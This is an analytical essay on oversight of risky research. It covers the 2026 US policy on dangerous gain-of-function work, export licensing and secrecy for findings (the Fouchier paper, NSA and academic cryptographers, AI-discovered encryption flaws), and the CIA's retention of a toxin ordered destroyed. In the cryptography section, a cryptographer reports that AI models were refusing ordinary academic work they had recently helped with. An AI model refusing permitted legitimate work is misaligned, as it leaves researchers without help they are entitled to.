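Investigators who attest that their work is not dangerous may never deal with the review body. The process is much longer for those who report potential DGOF. For example, a university laboratory might want to study how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a new drug. Its head decides that the project could involve the third outcome and attests in writing that it is potential DGOF.

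She and the university's review committee write the initial analysis of risks and benefits, and she names the key people on the project and any foreign partners. If the agency is interested, the full assessment and the risk mitigation plan follow. The plan must include changes that would keep the experiments from becoming DGOF. It might also limit access to the laboratory, protect its computers or require her to alert a journal before submitting a paper. The agency sends everything to the independent third-party review body, which can ask for more.

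That body will include microbiologists and doctors as well as specialists in law enforcement, ethics and cybersecurity. The P3CO committee's membership was secret, but this body must publish its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Intelligence and defence agencies will be able to contribute what they know.

If the agency then awards the grant, she must follow the plan, with a yearly check by the committee, and tell the agency if the aims or the key people change. If she has to halt the work because it has become riskier than expected, the agency may adjust the plan or send it back for review.

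These changes would have addressed at least one weakness in NIH's handling of the Wuhan proposal, where a programme officer and a grants manager could accept a safeguard that the grantee had written. A named body outside the funding agency would now examine such a safeguard, but only if someone had first classified the project as potentially dangerous.

### Penalties

A whole institution can lose its current funding, and its eligibility for federal life-science money for up to five years, because the agency may treat one scientist's violation as the employer's. A large medical school could then have to close laboratories that had nothing to do with the offence. Under the policy, these penalties "may" follow, and there is no minimum.

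The policy also provides a basis for lawsuits under the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government. Every grant and contract must state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. Someone who knowingly makes a false claim can owe three times the government's loss, plus a fine for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a university official who signed hundreds of certificates without reading the applications could be liable even without intending to deceive anyone.

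The government would still have to prove that the violation was material to its decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that labelling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself make it material. If an agency knew of similar violations and kept paying, a defendant could use that as evidence that the rule was not material. Weak enforcement could therefore make later lawsuits harder to win.

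The Act may be most useful against senior scientists because a private person with evidence of fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. A technician who knew that the head of the laboratory had lied on an attestation could hire a lawyer and bypass the university. Suing one's own boss would still be frightening, but the case would no longer depend on an administrator's willingness to confront a star professor.

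A scientist or institution can also lose eligibility for five years for "failure to recognize and report unanticipated DGOF research", wording that does not require intent. A laboratory that honestly misread a surprising result might therefore face the same maximum penalty as one that hid it. Agencies have discretion to treat the two differently, and their guidance could commit them to do so.

### What the audits could catch

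To see how much protection the review body's random audits give, suppose that one investigator submits four false negative attestations in a year.

If the body audits 25% of all negative attestations, the most that the policy allows, each false one has a 75% chance of not being selected. The chance that none of the four is selected is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. If the auditors recognise every false statement they review, they have about a 68% chance of catching the investigator at least once.

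Auditors will sometimes miss false attestations because they start from the investigator's description. If they recognise only half of the false attestations they check, the chance of catching any one of them falls to 12.5%, and the chance of catching at least one of four falls to 41%. If the body audits a share *a* of all attestations and recognises a share *r* of the false ones it audits, it catches at least one of *n* false attestations with probability 1 − (1 − *ar*)ⁿ.

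The 25% in this example is a ceiling. The policy permits audits but does not require any, and the chances fall quickly at lower rates:

| Share audited | Caught at least once, if auditors recognise every false statement | Caught at least once, if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 68% | 41% |
| 10% | 34% | 19% |
| 5% | 19% | 10% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

Reaching the ceiling of one quarter would take a lot of staff. If agencies considered 20,000 life-science proposals for funding in a year and nearly all came with a negative attestation, that would be about 5,000 files, or 20 every working day. A body that must also review the difficult cases within 90 days would probably choose a much lower rate.

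The calculation also assumes that each check is independent of the others, but an investigator who can make a project sound routine will probably do it the same way each time. If the auditors had a 50% chance of understanding the field well enough to see through all four descriptions, and otherwise saw through none, the chance of catching the investigator at the 25% rate would be 34%, not 41%. On the other hand, auditors who found one false attestation would surely look at that investigator's other applications, so a single discovery could expose all four.

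The policy leaves unclear which files the auditors will receive. It allows them to sample "all negative attestations", but it requires agencies to send attestations to the review body for proposals that involve potential DGOF or foreign work of concern. An agency could read this narrowly and keep the rest in its own records. The White House science and budget offices have a right to audit those records, so the gap can be fixed, but the guidance should give the review body direct access.

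A senior insider can prevent a tip-off or a referral by staying silent, but not a random check. Even a 5% audit would produce an estimate of how often investigators and agencies wrongly leave dangerous work out of review, which P3CO never had. To get that estimate, the body would need to publish how many files it checked and how many it disagreed with. The policy requires it to publish its recommendations, but not its audit results.

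### Where senior insiders keep control

Bhattacharya wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer mark their own homework. This is partly true. Agencies must send every proposal they accept as potential DGOF to the review body, and an independent group will see each one. But agency staff still decide whether to accept an investigator's claim that a proposal is not potential DGOF, and the agency still decides what to fund after the review body gives its opinion.

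If an agency rejected the review body's advice, its leaders would not have to explain why in public. They would send the White House an annual report on reviewed research, and officials there could ask questions. Outsiders could try to compare the body's published recommendations with public lists of grants, though the body may omit confidential business details and anything that might compromise national security.

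The review body's independence also has limits. Funding agencies establish it, and the policy allows government officials to serve on it. A rule against conflicts of interest should keep officials from judging grants in which they have a stake, but it may not exclude their colleagues at the same agency, whose budget and reputation depend on such grants. The Executive Office of the President has the final say over every agency's implementation plan, so political appointees could strengthen or quietly weaken the system.

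Department and agency heads can also request a faster review, after consulting the White House science office and the president's national security adviser. The project must respond directly to a declared health or agricultural emergency, or be critical to national security, and its potential benefits must exceed its risks. The review body must finish within 30 days. This could save lives in an epidemic, and the agency still has to go through review. But the official making the request has already concluded that the benefits exceed the risks, which is much of what the reviewers are supposed to determine. Reviewers who disagree would have to contradict a department or agency head on that deadline.

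The ban does not cover privately funded research. Universities that take federal life-science money must report dangerous research funded from other sources, but the policy does not forbid such research and only "strongly" encourages universities to have procedures for preventing it. The reports go to a federal agency once a year and may count as proprietary business information, so the public might never learn of the work.

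Computational work is mostly exempt too. Scientists may use software, including artificial intelligence, to design new forms of biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent in a laboratory. This is a sensible starting point for a funding rule, since a design on a computer cannot infect anyone and many such designs would never work. The exemption fits less well with the policy's own concern about dangerous knowledge, because a design can spread without any laboratory. The science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, a feature that Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) emphasises. The policy gives the group no power to stop a project.

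The new policy closes some earlier gaps. Unlike P3CO, it applies to every federal agency that funds life-science research, and it covers scientists in the government's own laboratories. A section chief at NIH therefore has to attest just as a university professor does.

### The deadlines

The policy is dated 20 July 2026, but the government did not release it until 28 July. Its deadlines run from "issuance", which more naturally means the printed date. On that reading, agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance and publish the list of foreign entities of concern. Huxiu (虎嗅网) gives 26 October for the review body, which is the deadline if counted from the release.

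There is no clear evidence that agencies met either deadline. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, has entries up to 16 November and still advises institutions to watch for guidance on the policy. It does include NIH guidance, released on 13 November, on a different biosecurity rule about screening orders for synthetic DNA. NIH might have published its guidance on the policy on the last permitted day, or later. There also appears to have been no announcement of the review body's members, although the policy requires their names to be provided.

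Agencies might argue that the guidance is not late, because one part of the policy gives them 120 days to issue it and another gives department heads 180 days, until 16 January 2027. By that date, universities must also have a review committee, a designated official, training for researchers and procedures for identifying dangerous work, and every federal life-science grant and contract must include new terms. If agencies take the longer period, universities could receive the guidance on the day they must comply with it. In *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain of Function Research*, the law firm Butler Snow advised institutions to start preparing without waiting for the guidance.

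The delay matters most to the scientists whose projects NIH has suspended. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that the suspension will end once agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. The 40 projects cannot go through review until then. Agencies face no penalty for missing their deadlines, but a tuberculosis laboratory may lose staff and samples each month it waits. The 2014 pause also lasted far longer than its planners intended.

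### Too vague or too weak

Lipsitch, who is now at Stanford, said the possibilities for the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as Reardon (2026) reported in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. His view carries some weight because he has long wanted stricter rules and liked the 2024 policy.

Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins immunologist, is more hostile. She believes the government intends "to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease. She also objects that scientists run experiments because they cannot predict the results, so they will unintentionally break a rule based on prediction. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) expects the policy to "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function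 research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

In its summary, the government promises a "single, clear standard" and says the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research (U.S. Government). The 40 suspended projects make that hard to accept. NIH chose them under the executive order's definition, which was narrower as written, and still halted work on a curable disease and on antibodies. The new review process may release many of the projects, and how quickly it does so will be the first good test of whether the critics are right about overreach.

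Vague wording can also make a rule too weak. A senior scientist who knows the system and has a supportive university and a friendly programme officer can read "substantial risk" narrowly, attest that the work is not dangerous and probably never be audited. A cautious young scientist with no legal advice, meanwhile, may abandon a harmless project because the penalties are so severe. The policy could therefore let dangerous research through while discouraging safe research. Published examples of what the policy does and does not cover would help with both problems, as would a way for scientists to get a ruling before they apply.

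### The Risky Research Review Act

Rand Paul, the Republican senator whose committee released the Munster emails, wants Congress to take the final decision on funding high-risk research away from the funding agencies. Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'* reports that he has introduced bills for independent oversight several times. His Risky Research Review Act, which dates from 2024, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, an independent agency within the executive branch. Most of its members would be scientists and security experts from outside government. Federal agencies could not fund high-risk life-science research without the board's approval.

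Paul's bill differs from the July policy mainly in making the board's vote binding. The head of NIH could not overrule the board on the grounds that a project was important to NIH. The bill would also establish the board in law, so a new president could not abolish it by executive order, which is how Trump ended the 2024 policy.

A statute, however, is harder to correct than a policy. Carrie Wolinetz, who once led NIH's science policy office, told a Senate committee in July 2024 that the pace of science called for "flexible, responsive oversight instruments" (Wolinetz (2024)). The White House must review the July policy at least every four years and can rewrite a bad definition at any time. Congress might take much longer to amend a definition written into law. A board with a veto could also delay research during an epidemic, or a president could fill it with people who oppose the research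 in principle.

The bill would do less to ensure that high-risk projects reach the board, because it would still rely on applicants to declare them. An investigator willing to sign a false statement under the July policy could sign one under the Act, so the board would need its own audits and enough specialists to understand the research it reviewed. The bill also covers only federal funding, so privately funded laboratories would remain as free as they are now.

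## Export licences and secrecy requests for research findings

The July 2026 policy and Paul's bill both work by withholding money. Neither would stop scientists from describing an experiment they have already done, and sometimes the description itself is dangerous. A government can control a finding by requiring an export licence before the information goes abroad, or by ordering the author to keep it secret. If it has neither power, it can only ask. By December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had reportedly asked three AI companies to pause research on breaking encryption. It knew about their progress mainly because the companies had told it.

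### When a conversation counts as an export

American export law covers "technology", meaning the information someone needs to develop, make or use a listed item. A company exports technology when it emails a design to a customer in another country or explains it to them over the telephone. If an engineer in California teaches a controlled manufacturing process to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the law also treats the lesson as an export to China, called a deemed export. The employer needs a licence for it if sending the same information to China would require one. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or to people with asylum.

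Without exceptions, export rules would make many university seminars illegal, so the regulations contain two broad exemptions. One covers published information, including manuscripts submitted for publication. The other covers fundamental research, which means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and whose researchers have accepted no commercial or security limits on sharing them. President Reagan set out the principle in a 1985 directive, which said that if an agency needs to keep federally funded basic research secret, it should classify it. The fundamental research exemption covers only results, so a laboratory may still need a licence to ship a virus sample or to show foreign students controlled information that a company supplied for the project.

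A researcher who agrees to withhold a result can lose the exemption from export licensing, because the result is no longer publicly available. If the journals had followed the American advisory board's first advice on the bird flu papers and left out the mutations, a virologist who privately sent those details to a vaccine laboratory abroad might have needed a licence.

Researchers usually judge for themselves whether an exemption applies, and they can be badly wrong. J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on a US Air Force project to steer drones with plasma. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to technical data from the project and took some of it to China. Roth maintained that the law did not cover such early research, although the university's export control officer had told him that it did. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a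 judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The officer could see the problem by comparing a contract with a list of students, but it is much harder to notice that an unpublished idea is dangerous.

### The Dutch licence for the bird flu paper

The Dutch government required Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence under a 2009 European Union regulation on dual-use goods. The regulation's control list included highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and the technology for developing or producing them. It exempted information already in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which it defined as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles rather than for a practical purpose. Dutch officials decided that Fouchier's paper qualified for neither exemption.

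Fouchier at first threatened to publish without a licence, which could have meant up to six years in prison. In late April 2012 he applied under protest. The government granted the licence within days, and *Science* published the paper in June. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's similar study appeared in *Nature* in May without an export licence, because American rules exempted research meant for publication.

Export licensing is poorly suited to journal articles. Licensing officials normally ask who will receive an item and what they want it for, and can refuse one buyer while approving another. A published paper goes to everybody, so the Dutch officials could only allow it or ban it. They also didn't insist on a licence until after Fouchier had submitted the first version to *Science* in 2011 and the members of the American board had read it.

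Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the export licence requirement in court even though it had received the licence. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It held that making the virus spread through the air was a practical aim, so the work was not basic research. It also held that the paper contained new information, even if the individual methods were already public. Under this reading, few virologists could rely on the public-domain exemption, because journals seldom publish papers without new information.

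In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set the judgment aside on procedural grounds. The court held that Erasmus had no case to bring because it had already received its licence, and did not decide whether the government had been right to require one. The EU replaced the regulation in 2021 but kept both exemptions. Under current guidance for universities, research is less likely to be exempt the closer it is to a practical application. This is hard to judge for an experiment that is both a study of evolution and a method for altering a virus. National authorities still decide individual cases, so virologists in different EU countries could get different decisions on similar papers.

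Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and the argument in the United States had made them world news, so the Dutch government did not depend on him to alert it. Officials could also draw on the American board's second opinion, which favoured publication. But a virologist who attracted less attention would have had to recognise that the paper might need a licence and apply for one. If that virologist had sincerely considered it basic research, the licensing office would probably never have heard of it.

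### The NSA and academic cryptographers

For decades, the NSA knew far more about cryptography than anyone at a university. In 1974 an IBM team designing what became the US national encryption standard discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept it secret. The company and the agency held the knowledge for about 16 years before two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered the method and published it around 1990. Don Coppersmith of IBM did not confirm until 1994 that his team had known about it.

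The NSA had less success with universities. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. British intelligence had already discovered it but had told nobody outside the intelligence world. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, to warn that papers planned for a conference that autumn might break arms export law. Meyer wrote as a private member, and the NSA later said he had acted on his own.

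The letter worried people anyway. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology delayed posting copies of their paper on RSA, a public-key system that much of the internet later adopted. Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend Hellman if the government prosecuted, but they were less sure about his students, so he read out two students' papers himself at the conference. No prosecution followed. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that requiring export licences for cryptographers' ideas would be unconstitutional.

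The government had a stronger power over inventors under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the patent office forbid an applicant to disclose an invention if a defence agency considers it dangerous. In spring 1978 the office issued such an order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied to patent a cipher device. Davida faced up to two years in prison if he discussed his work. The university's chancellor protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within weeks. Officials could easily learn about Davida's device because he had to describe it in full to apply for a patent, but the Act gave them no such access to work that a cryptographer sent straight to a journal.

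Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then looked for an arrangement that researchers would accept. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publishing. The agency could ask for changes, which authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Many researchers took part, and the NSA seldom objected. This review was probably the best use the government made of its expertise, because people who understood the mathematics read the papers. Authors also had reason to cooperate if they believed the NSA would object only when it mattered.

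The scheme still depended on everyone who had a copy of a paper respecting the request. Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had read out in 1977, was working at Xerox in 1989 when the NSA objected to one of his papers. Xerox agreed not to publish it, but someone with a copy gave it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

### Bernstein v. United States

The legal fight resumed in 1992, when Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The department answered that Snuffle was a munition. Bernstein sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code, the human-readable form of a program, counts as speech under the First Amendment. She then held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint,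 meaning a restriction imposed before publication, because officials could delay or refuse a licence without justifying the decision to a judge.

A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one, but withdrew its decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules and allowed people to publish most encryption source code online after notifying officials. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling from the appeals court. Another appeals court accepted in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000 that source code is protected speech, but it did not strike down the rules. A future government could still argue that some code or mathematical result is dangerous enough to restrict.

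By then the controls were failing for practical reasons as well. They did not apply to printed books, so supporters of PGP, an encryption program by Phil Zimmermann, printed its source code, took the books abroad and scanned them. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Refusing a licence could no longer keep strong encryption from a foreign buyer, although it could cost an American company a sale. The NSA could still judge which ideas were dangerous, but by the 1990s too many people outside government could produce them without its help.

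### The 2026 discoveries

Recent AI models have made some of the most important expertise scarce again, this time by concentrating it in a few companies. In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing its results. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that Anthropic's researchers found with an AI model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them helped designers without putting anyone's data at risk.

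Later discoveries did affect systems in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They do not name any algorithm, but say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect post-quantum standards, the newer encryption that the federal standards agency has approved to withstand quantum computers.

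The public does not know which algorithms are weak, so it depends on the companies and the government to assess the risk. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two official notices of 2 December. In one, three federal bodies including the NSA found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The notices may be consistent, because the NSA is responsible for military and intelligence secrets that must stay safe for decades, but outsiders cannot check this.

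### The reported request to pause

On 3 December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). A Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), adds that Google had paused too. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google's work had almost stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

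VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied, and the joint statement does not announce a pause. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December. The agency could deny slowing AI in general and still have made a narrower request about code-breaking. Several news organisations have independently described such a request, but its exact terms are not public.

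The NSA may have requested secrecy because it had little power to order it. The government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, since some information about them is secret by law even if a private citizen works it out. A patent secrecy order requires a patent application, and export rules exempt published research. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) calls the request a directive but says the NSA's legal authority is unclear. Officials may lawfully ask a company to keep something quiet, but threatening the company could violate the First Amendment, as the Supreme Court held in 2024 in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*. There is no public evidence of a threat here, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the government is right to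 make such decisions about code-breaking.

The agency is reportedly considering firmer rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the NSA see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, who might need exemptions. One of Reuters' sources said classification could cause some non-American cryptographers to lose access to their own work. Companies that agree to keep findings secret might also lose the fundamental research exemption, so explaining a new attack to a foreign colleague could become a deemed export.

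The NSA is well placed to judge discoveries once it sees them. VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the most advanced models and deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. But company researchers must first find a weakness and recognise its importance. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and a federal AI testing centre that they were advancing much faster than expected. Under a first-look rule, each company would still decide which findings are "significant", just as a virologist decides whether to attest that a project is dangerous.

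### Whether slowing the research would help

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but not slower research. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that encryption becomes trusted by withstanding repeated attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but most cryptographers have accepted her point for decades. The joint statement cites her article approvingly, which suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI are uneasy about a long pause.

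The history of differential cryptanalysis is a partial answer to her. The secrecy eventually failed, but it lasted about 16 years. Officials can now hope for much less time, since one of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. Even a few months could be useful if companies used them to replace vulnerable encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work, which is a good reason to let fewer people see a completed attack, and perhaps to avoid completing it.

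A pause on looking for weaknesses is harder to justify, because it would not protect messages that a foreign agency has already recorded and plans to decrypt later, and it could leave defenders unaware of problems in the encryption they are moving to. On 30 November Anthropic published findings about lattices, the mathematical structures behind much post-quantum encryption. Goldwasser explains that the new attack applies only to certain structured lattices and would need astronomical quantum computing resources to threaten systems in use. People have this reassurance because researchers looked for weaknesses. Castro (2026) likewise warns in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limiting the search could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

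The NSA both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it may want to keep using a flaw that everyone else would want to fix. In 2014 the standards agency withdrew its recommendation of a random number generator after leaked documents strengthened suspicions that the NSA had planted a back door in it. The NSA has also used secret knowledge to protect people, as with the encryption standard of the 1970s, which turned out to resist differential cryptanalysis well. It has also publicly urged a move to safer encryption. An independent panel of cryptographers with clearances could help decide which findings to withhold and for how long, so that the NSA would not decide alone.

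University researchers may bear much of the burden. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, an essay of 8 December, the cryptographer Grubbs (2026) accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but calls the restrictions under discussion potentially catastrophic for public research. Colleagues had told him that AI models were refusing ordinary academic work they would have helped with weeks earlier, and Anthropic announced sweeping new limits on such use while he was writing. In the 1970s the NSA had to persuade academics individually, because they needed little more than paper and a computer to do their work. If three companies now own the best tools, the agency can affect the whole field by talking to those companies.

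The cybersecurity researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". This is probably true over several years, especially as foreign models improve. Delay can still be useful, because encryption can be replaced, and the old weakness matters much less once a safer version is in place. Nobody can update human immune systems against a published virus in the same way. Temporary secrecy therefore makes more sense for an encryption flaw than for most dangerous biology, provided that the organisations at risk know enough to act.

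### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not letting foreigners use them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company could therefore run a restricted model on its own computers for a customer in Europe, monitoring use and cutting off access if needed, but might need a licence to install the model on the customer's machines.

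The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. This exemption seems narrower than the American one, which also covers manuscripts on their way to publication. The difference matters most for companies that release their models' weights, the numbers needed to run them. A model whose weights are already public would be exempt, but a new one might need a licence before its first release, when officials could still prevent it from spreading.

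The ministry says that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that it aims partly to prevent misuse. To apply the rules, it would need to know what a new model can do, and the developer will usually find out first. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. Registration lets officials ask questions before a transfer, if the exporter recognises that its technology is on the list.

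## Weapons programmes that survived the orders to end them

A university or a company can decline a request from the NSA, and a foreign laboratory can ignore one from NIH. Governments have much more power over their own weapons programmes because they employ the staff, own the stocks and pay for everything. President Nixon used that power in 1969 and 1970 to end American work on biological weapons, but in 1975 the CIA discovered that its own staff had kept a poison he had ordered destroyed. By then the Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons and was secretly expanding a programme far larger than the American one had been.

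### Nixon's two orders

On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons, limited research to defence and asked the Defense Department for a plan to dispose of the stocks. His announcement left some doubt about whether the ban covered toxins, which are poisonous chemicals that living things produce and which cannot multiply or spread from person to person. After officials from several agencies studied the question, Nixon extended the ban to toxins on 14 February 1970, whether an organism or a chemist had made them. He ordered the destruction of all toxin weapons, and of any toxin stocks not needed for defensive research. A secret White House memorandum of 20 February repeated the policy to seven officials, including Richard Helms, the director of the CIA.

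The CIA had its own stock of germs and poisons, which a special unit at the army's Fort Detrick laboratories kept for it under a project called MKNAOMI that began in 1952. The stock included anthrax, smallpox and a shellfish toxin that kills very quickly. The CIA had supplied the toxin to Francis Gary Powers, the spy-plane pilot whom the Soviet Union shot down in 1960, so that he could kill himself if captured. The agency also had a nearly silent pistol that could fire poisoned darts. By the late 1960s it was paying about $75,000 a year, mostly to maintain the stockpile.

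These details come from *Intelligence Activities* (1976), the record of the Senate Church Committee's hearings in September 1975. The witnesses were recalling conversations from more than five years earlier and disagreed about some of them.

### How the order reached the laboratory

Helms testified that he and Thomas Karamessines, who ran covert operations, agreed to end the project. Karamessines said he told Sidney Gottlieb, the head of the technical division, to close it and to return any material the CIA held to Fort Detrick to be destroyed. Gottlieb later reported that he had done so. Nobody put the order in writing. Helms had known both men for years and considered a conversation with them "as good as writing it in letters of blood".

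Nathan Gordon, a chemist who ran the branch responsible for the stockpile, said he never received a CIA order to destroy anything. He read about Nixon's decisions in the newspaper and then asked for copies of the press releases. He never saw the secret memorandum, and Helms doubted that it would have gone further than Karamessines. Only Gottlieb could have explained what he told Gordon, but he did not testify at these hearings.

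Gordon did put one thing in writing, a memorandum he drafted on 16 February 1970 for Karamessines to send to Helms. In it he listed ten germs and six toxins, including 5.193 grams of shellfish poison, and warned that the Defense Department might destroy them along with its own weapons. A private company in Baltimore had agreed to store them for no more than $75,000 a year if Helms wanted to keep them. Gottlieb decided against the idea and did not send the memorandum. Karamessines and Helms testified that they had never seen it.

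Gordon said he then went to Fort Detrick, closed the project and left the whole stockpile to the army. Some days later, a member of the army unit phoned and offered to return the shellfish toxin before the rest was sent to be destroyed. Gordon discussed the offer with his project officer and a technical consultant, and they accepted. None of them told Gottlieb or anyone else above them.

William Colby, the CIA's director by 1975, gave the events in a different order. He said a former branch chief, evidently Gordon, already had the toxin when his superior told him to have Fort Detrick destroy the CIA's materials, and that he passed on the instruction but left out the toxin. In Colby's version, Gordon therefore held the toxin back from an order he had received, whereas Gordon said he had carried out his instructions before accepting an offer of the toxin. A Defense Department official told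 the senators that his investigators had also heard conflicting accounts of who suggested the transfer.

### Eleven grams

The CIA eventually found 11.405 grams of the toxin, about two teaspoons. Roughly half a gram had been in the agency's storeroom since before 1970. The other 10.927 grams, about twice what Gordon said he had expected, came from Fort Detrick in two cans. The extra probably belonged to the army, which would mean somebody at Fort Detrick also saved part of the army's stock from destruction. Edward Schantz, who had worked on the toxin at Fort Detrick, told the Church Committee that 11 grams was about a third of all that anyone had ever produced.

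A CIA official estimated that this was enough to kill at least 14,000 people if they swallowed it. Gordon replied that killing that many people with it would require lining them up and injecting them one by one. He was right that two teaspoons of poison in a freezer were not a weapon of mass destruction, but it was still far more than the CIA could explain. Colby agreed that the quantity was excessive for research, and the agency did no research on it in five years.

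### Gordon's reasons

Gordon gave the senators three reasons for keeping the toxin. It had taken a great deal of money and effort to make, and there would be no more of it. He and his colleagues regarded it as a chemical, and Nixon had not ordered the destruction of chemical weapons. He also argued that Nixon's orders concerned military programmes, whereas the CIA was a civilian agency.

Documents that Gordon had at the time contradict the second reason. The February press release described toxins as chemical substances and covered them however they were made. Schantz had no doubt that the order applied to shellfish toxin. Gordon himself had listed it under "toxins" in his draft memorandum, as something the President's decision put at risk.

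His third argument was slightly stronger. Nixon had asked the Defense Department to plan the disposal, and the February press release did refer to "military programs for toxins". Robert Morgan, a Democratic senator, thought the committee was blaming the wrong man, because he found no sign that the government had ever issued rules for the disposal. However, the Defense Department's chronology shows that the secretary of defense sent recommendations in July 1970 and that Nixon approved a detailed plan in December. Helms did not recall hearing from the department about it. But the release's sentence ordering destruction was not limited to the military, and Helms never doubted that the order covered his agency.

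When senators challenged one of these arguments, Gordon tended to fall back on the other. Walter Mondale concluded that the President could have got his way only by inviting Gordon "over for dinner" to plead with him. Gordon had not consulted the CIA's lawyers. He said the idea had not occurred to him, because he saw the question as a technical one for chemists.

The first reason was probably the real one. Sayre Stevens, the CIA scientist who led the search for the toxin, said that the people who had worked on it "simply could not bear to have it destroyed". They could have tried to save it openly, since Nixon had exempted stocks needed for defensive research, and the army lawfully kept some toxin for that purpose. In 1975 medical researchers asked for the CIA's supply, and the committee voted unanimously to let the agency consider donating it. Gordon could have proposed the same thing in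 1970. But he wanted to have the toxin ready in case somebody senior asked for it for suicide pills or another operational use, which the exemption did not cover.

### Why nobody noticed for five years

Helms never checked that the material was gone. He thought all of it was at Fort Detrick. When Church asked who had told him it was destroyed, he said he had read about it in the newspapers. The army destroyed its stocks with great publicity, sometimes treating the same material several times to be sure, but it missed two cans that had already left the building.

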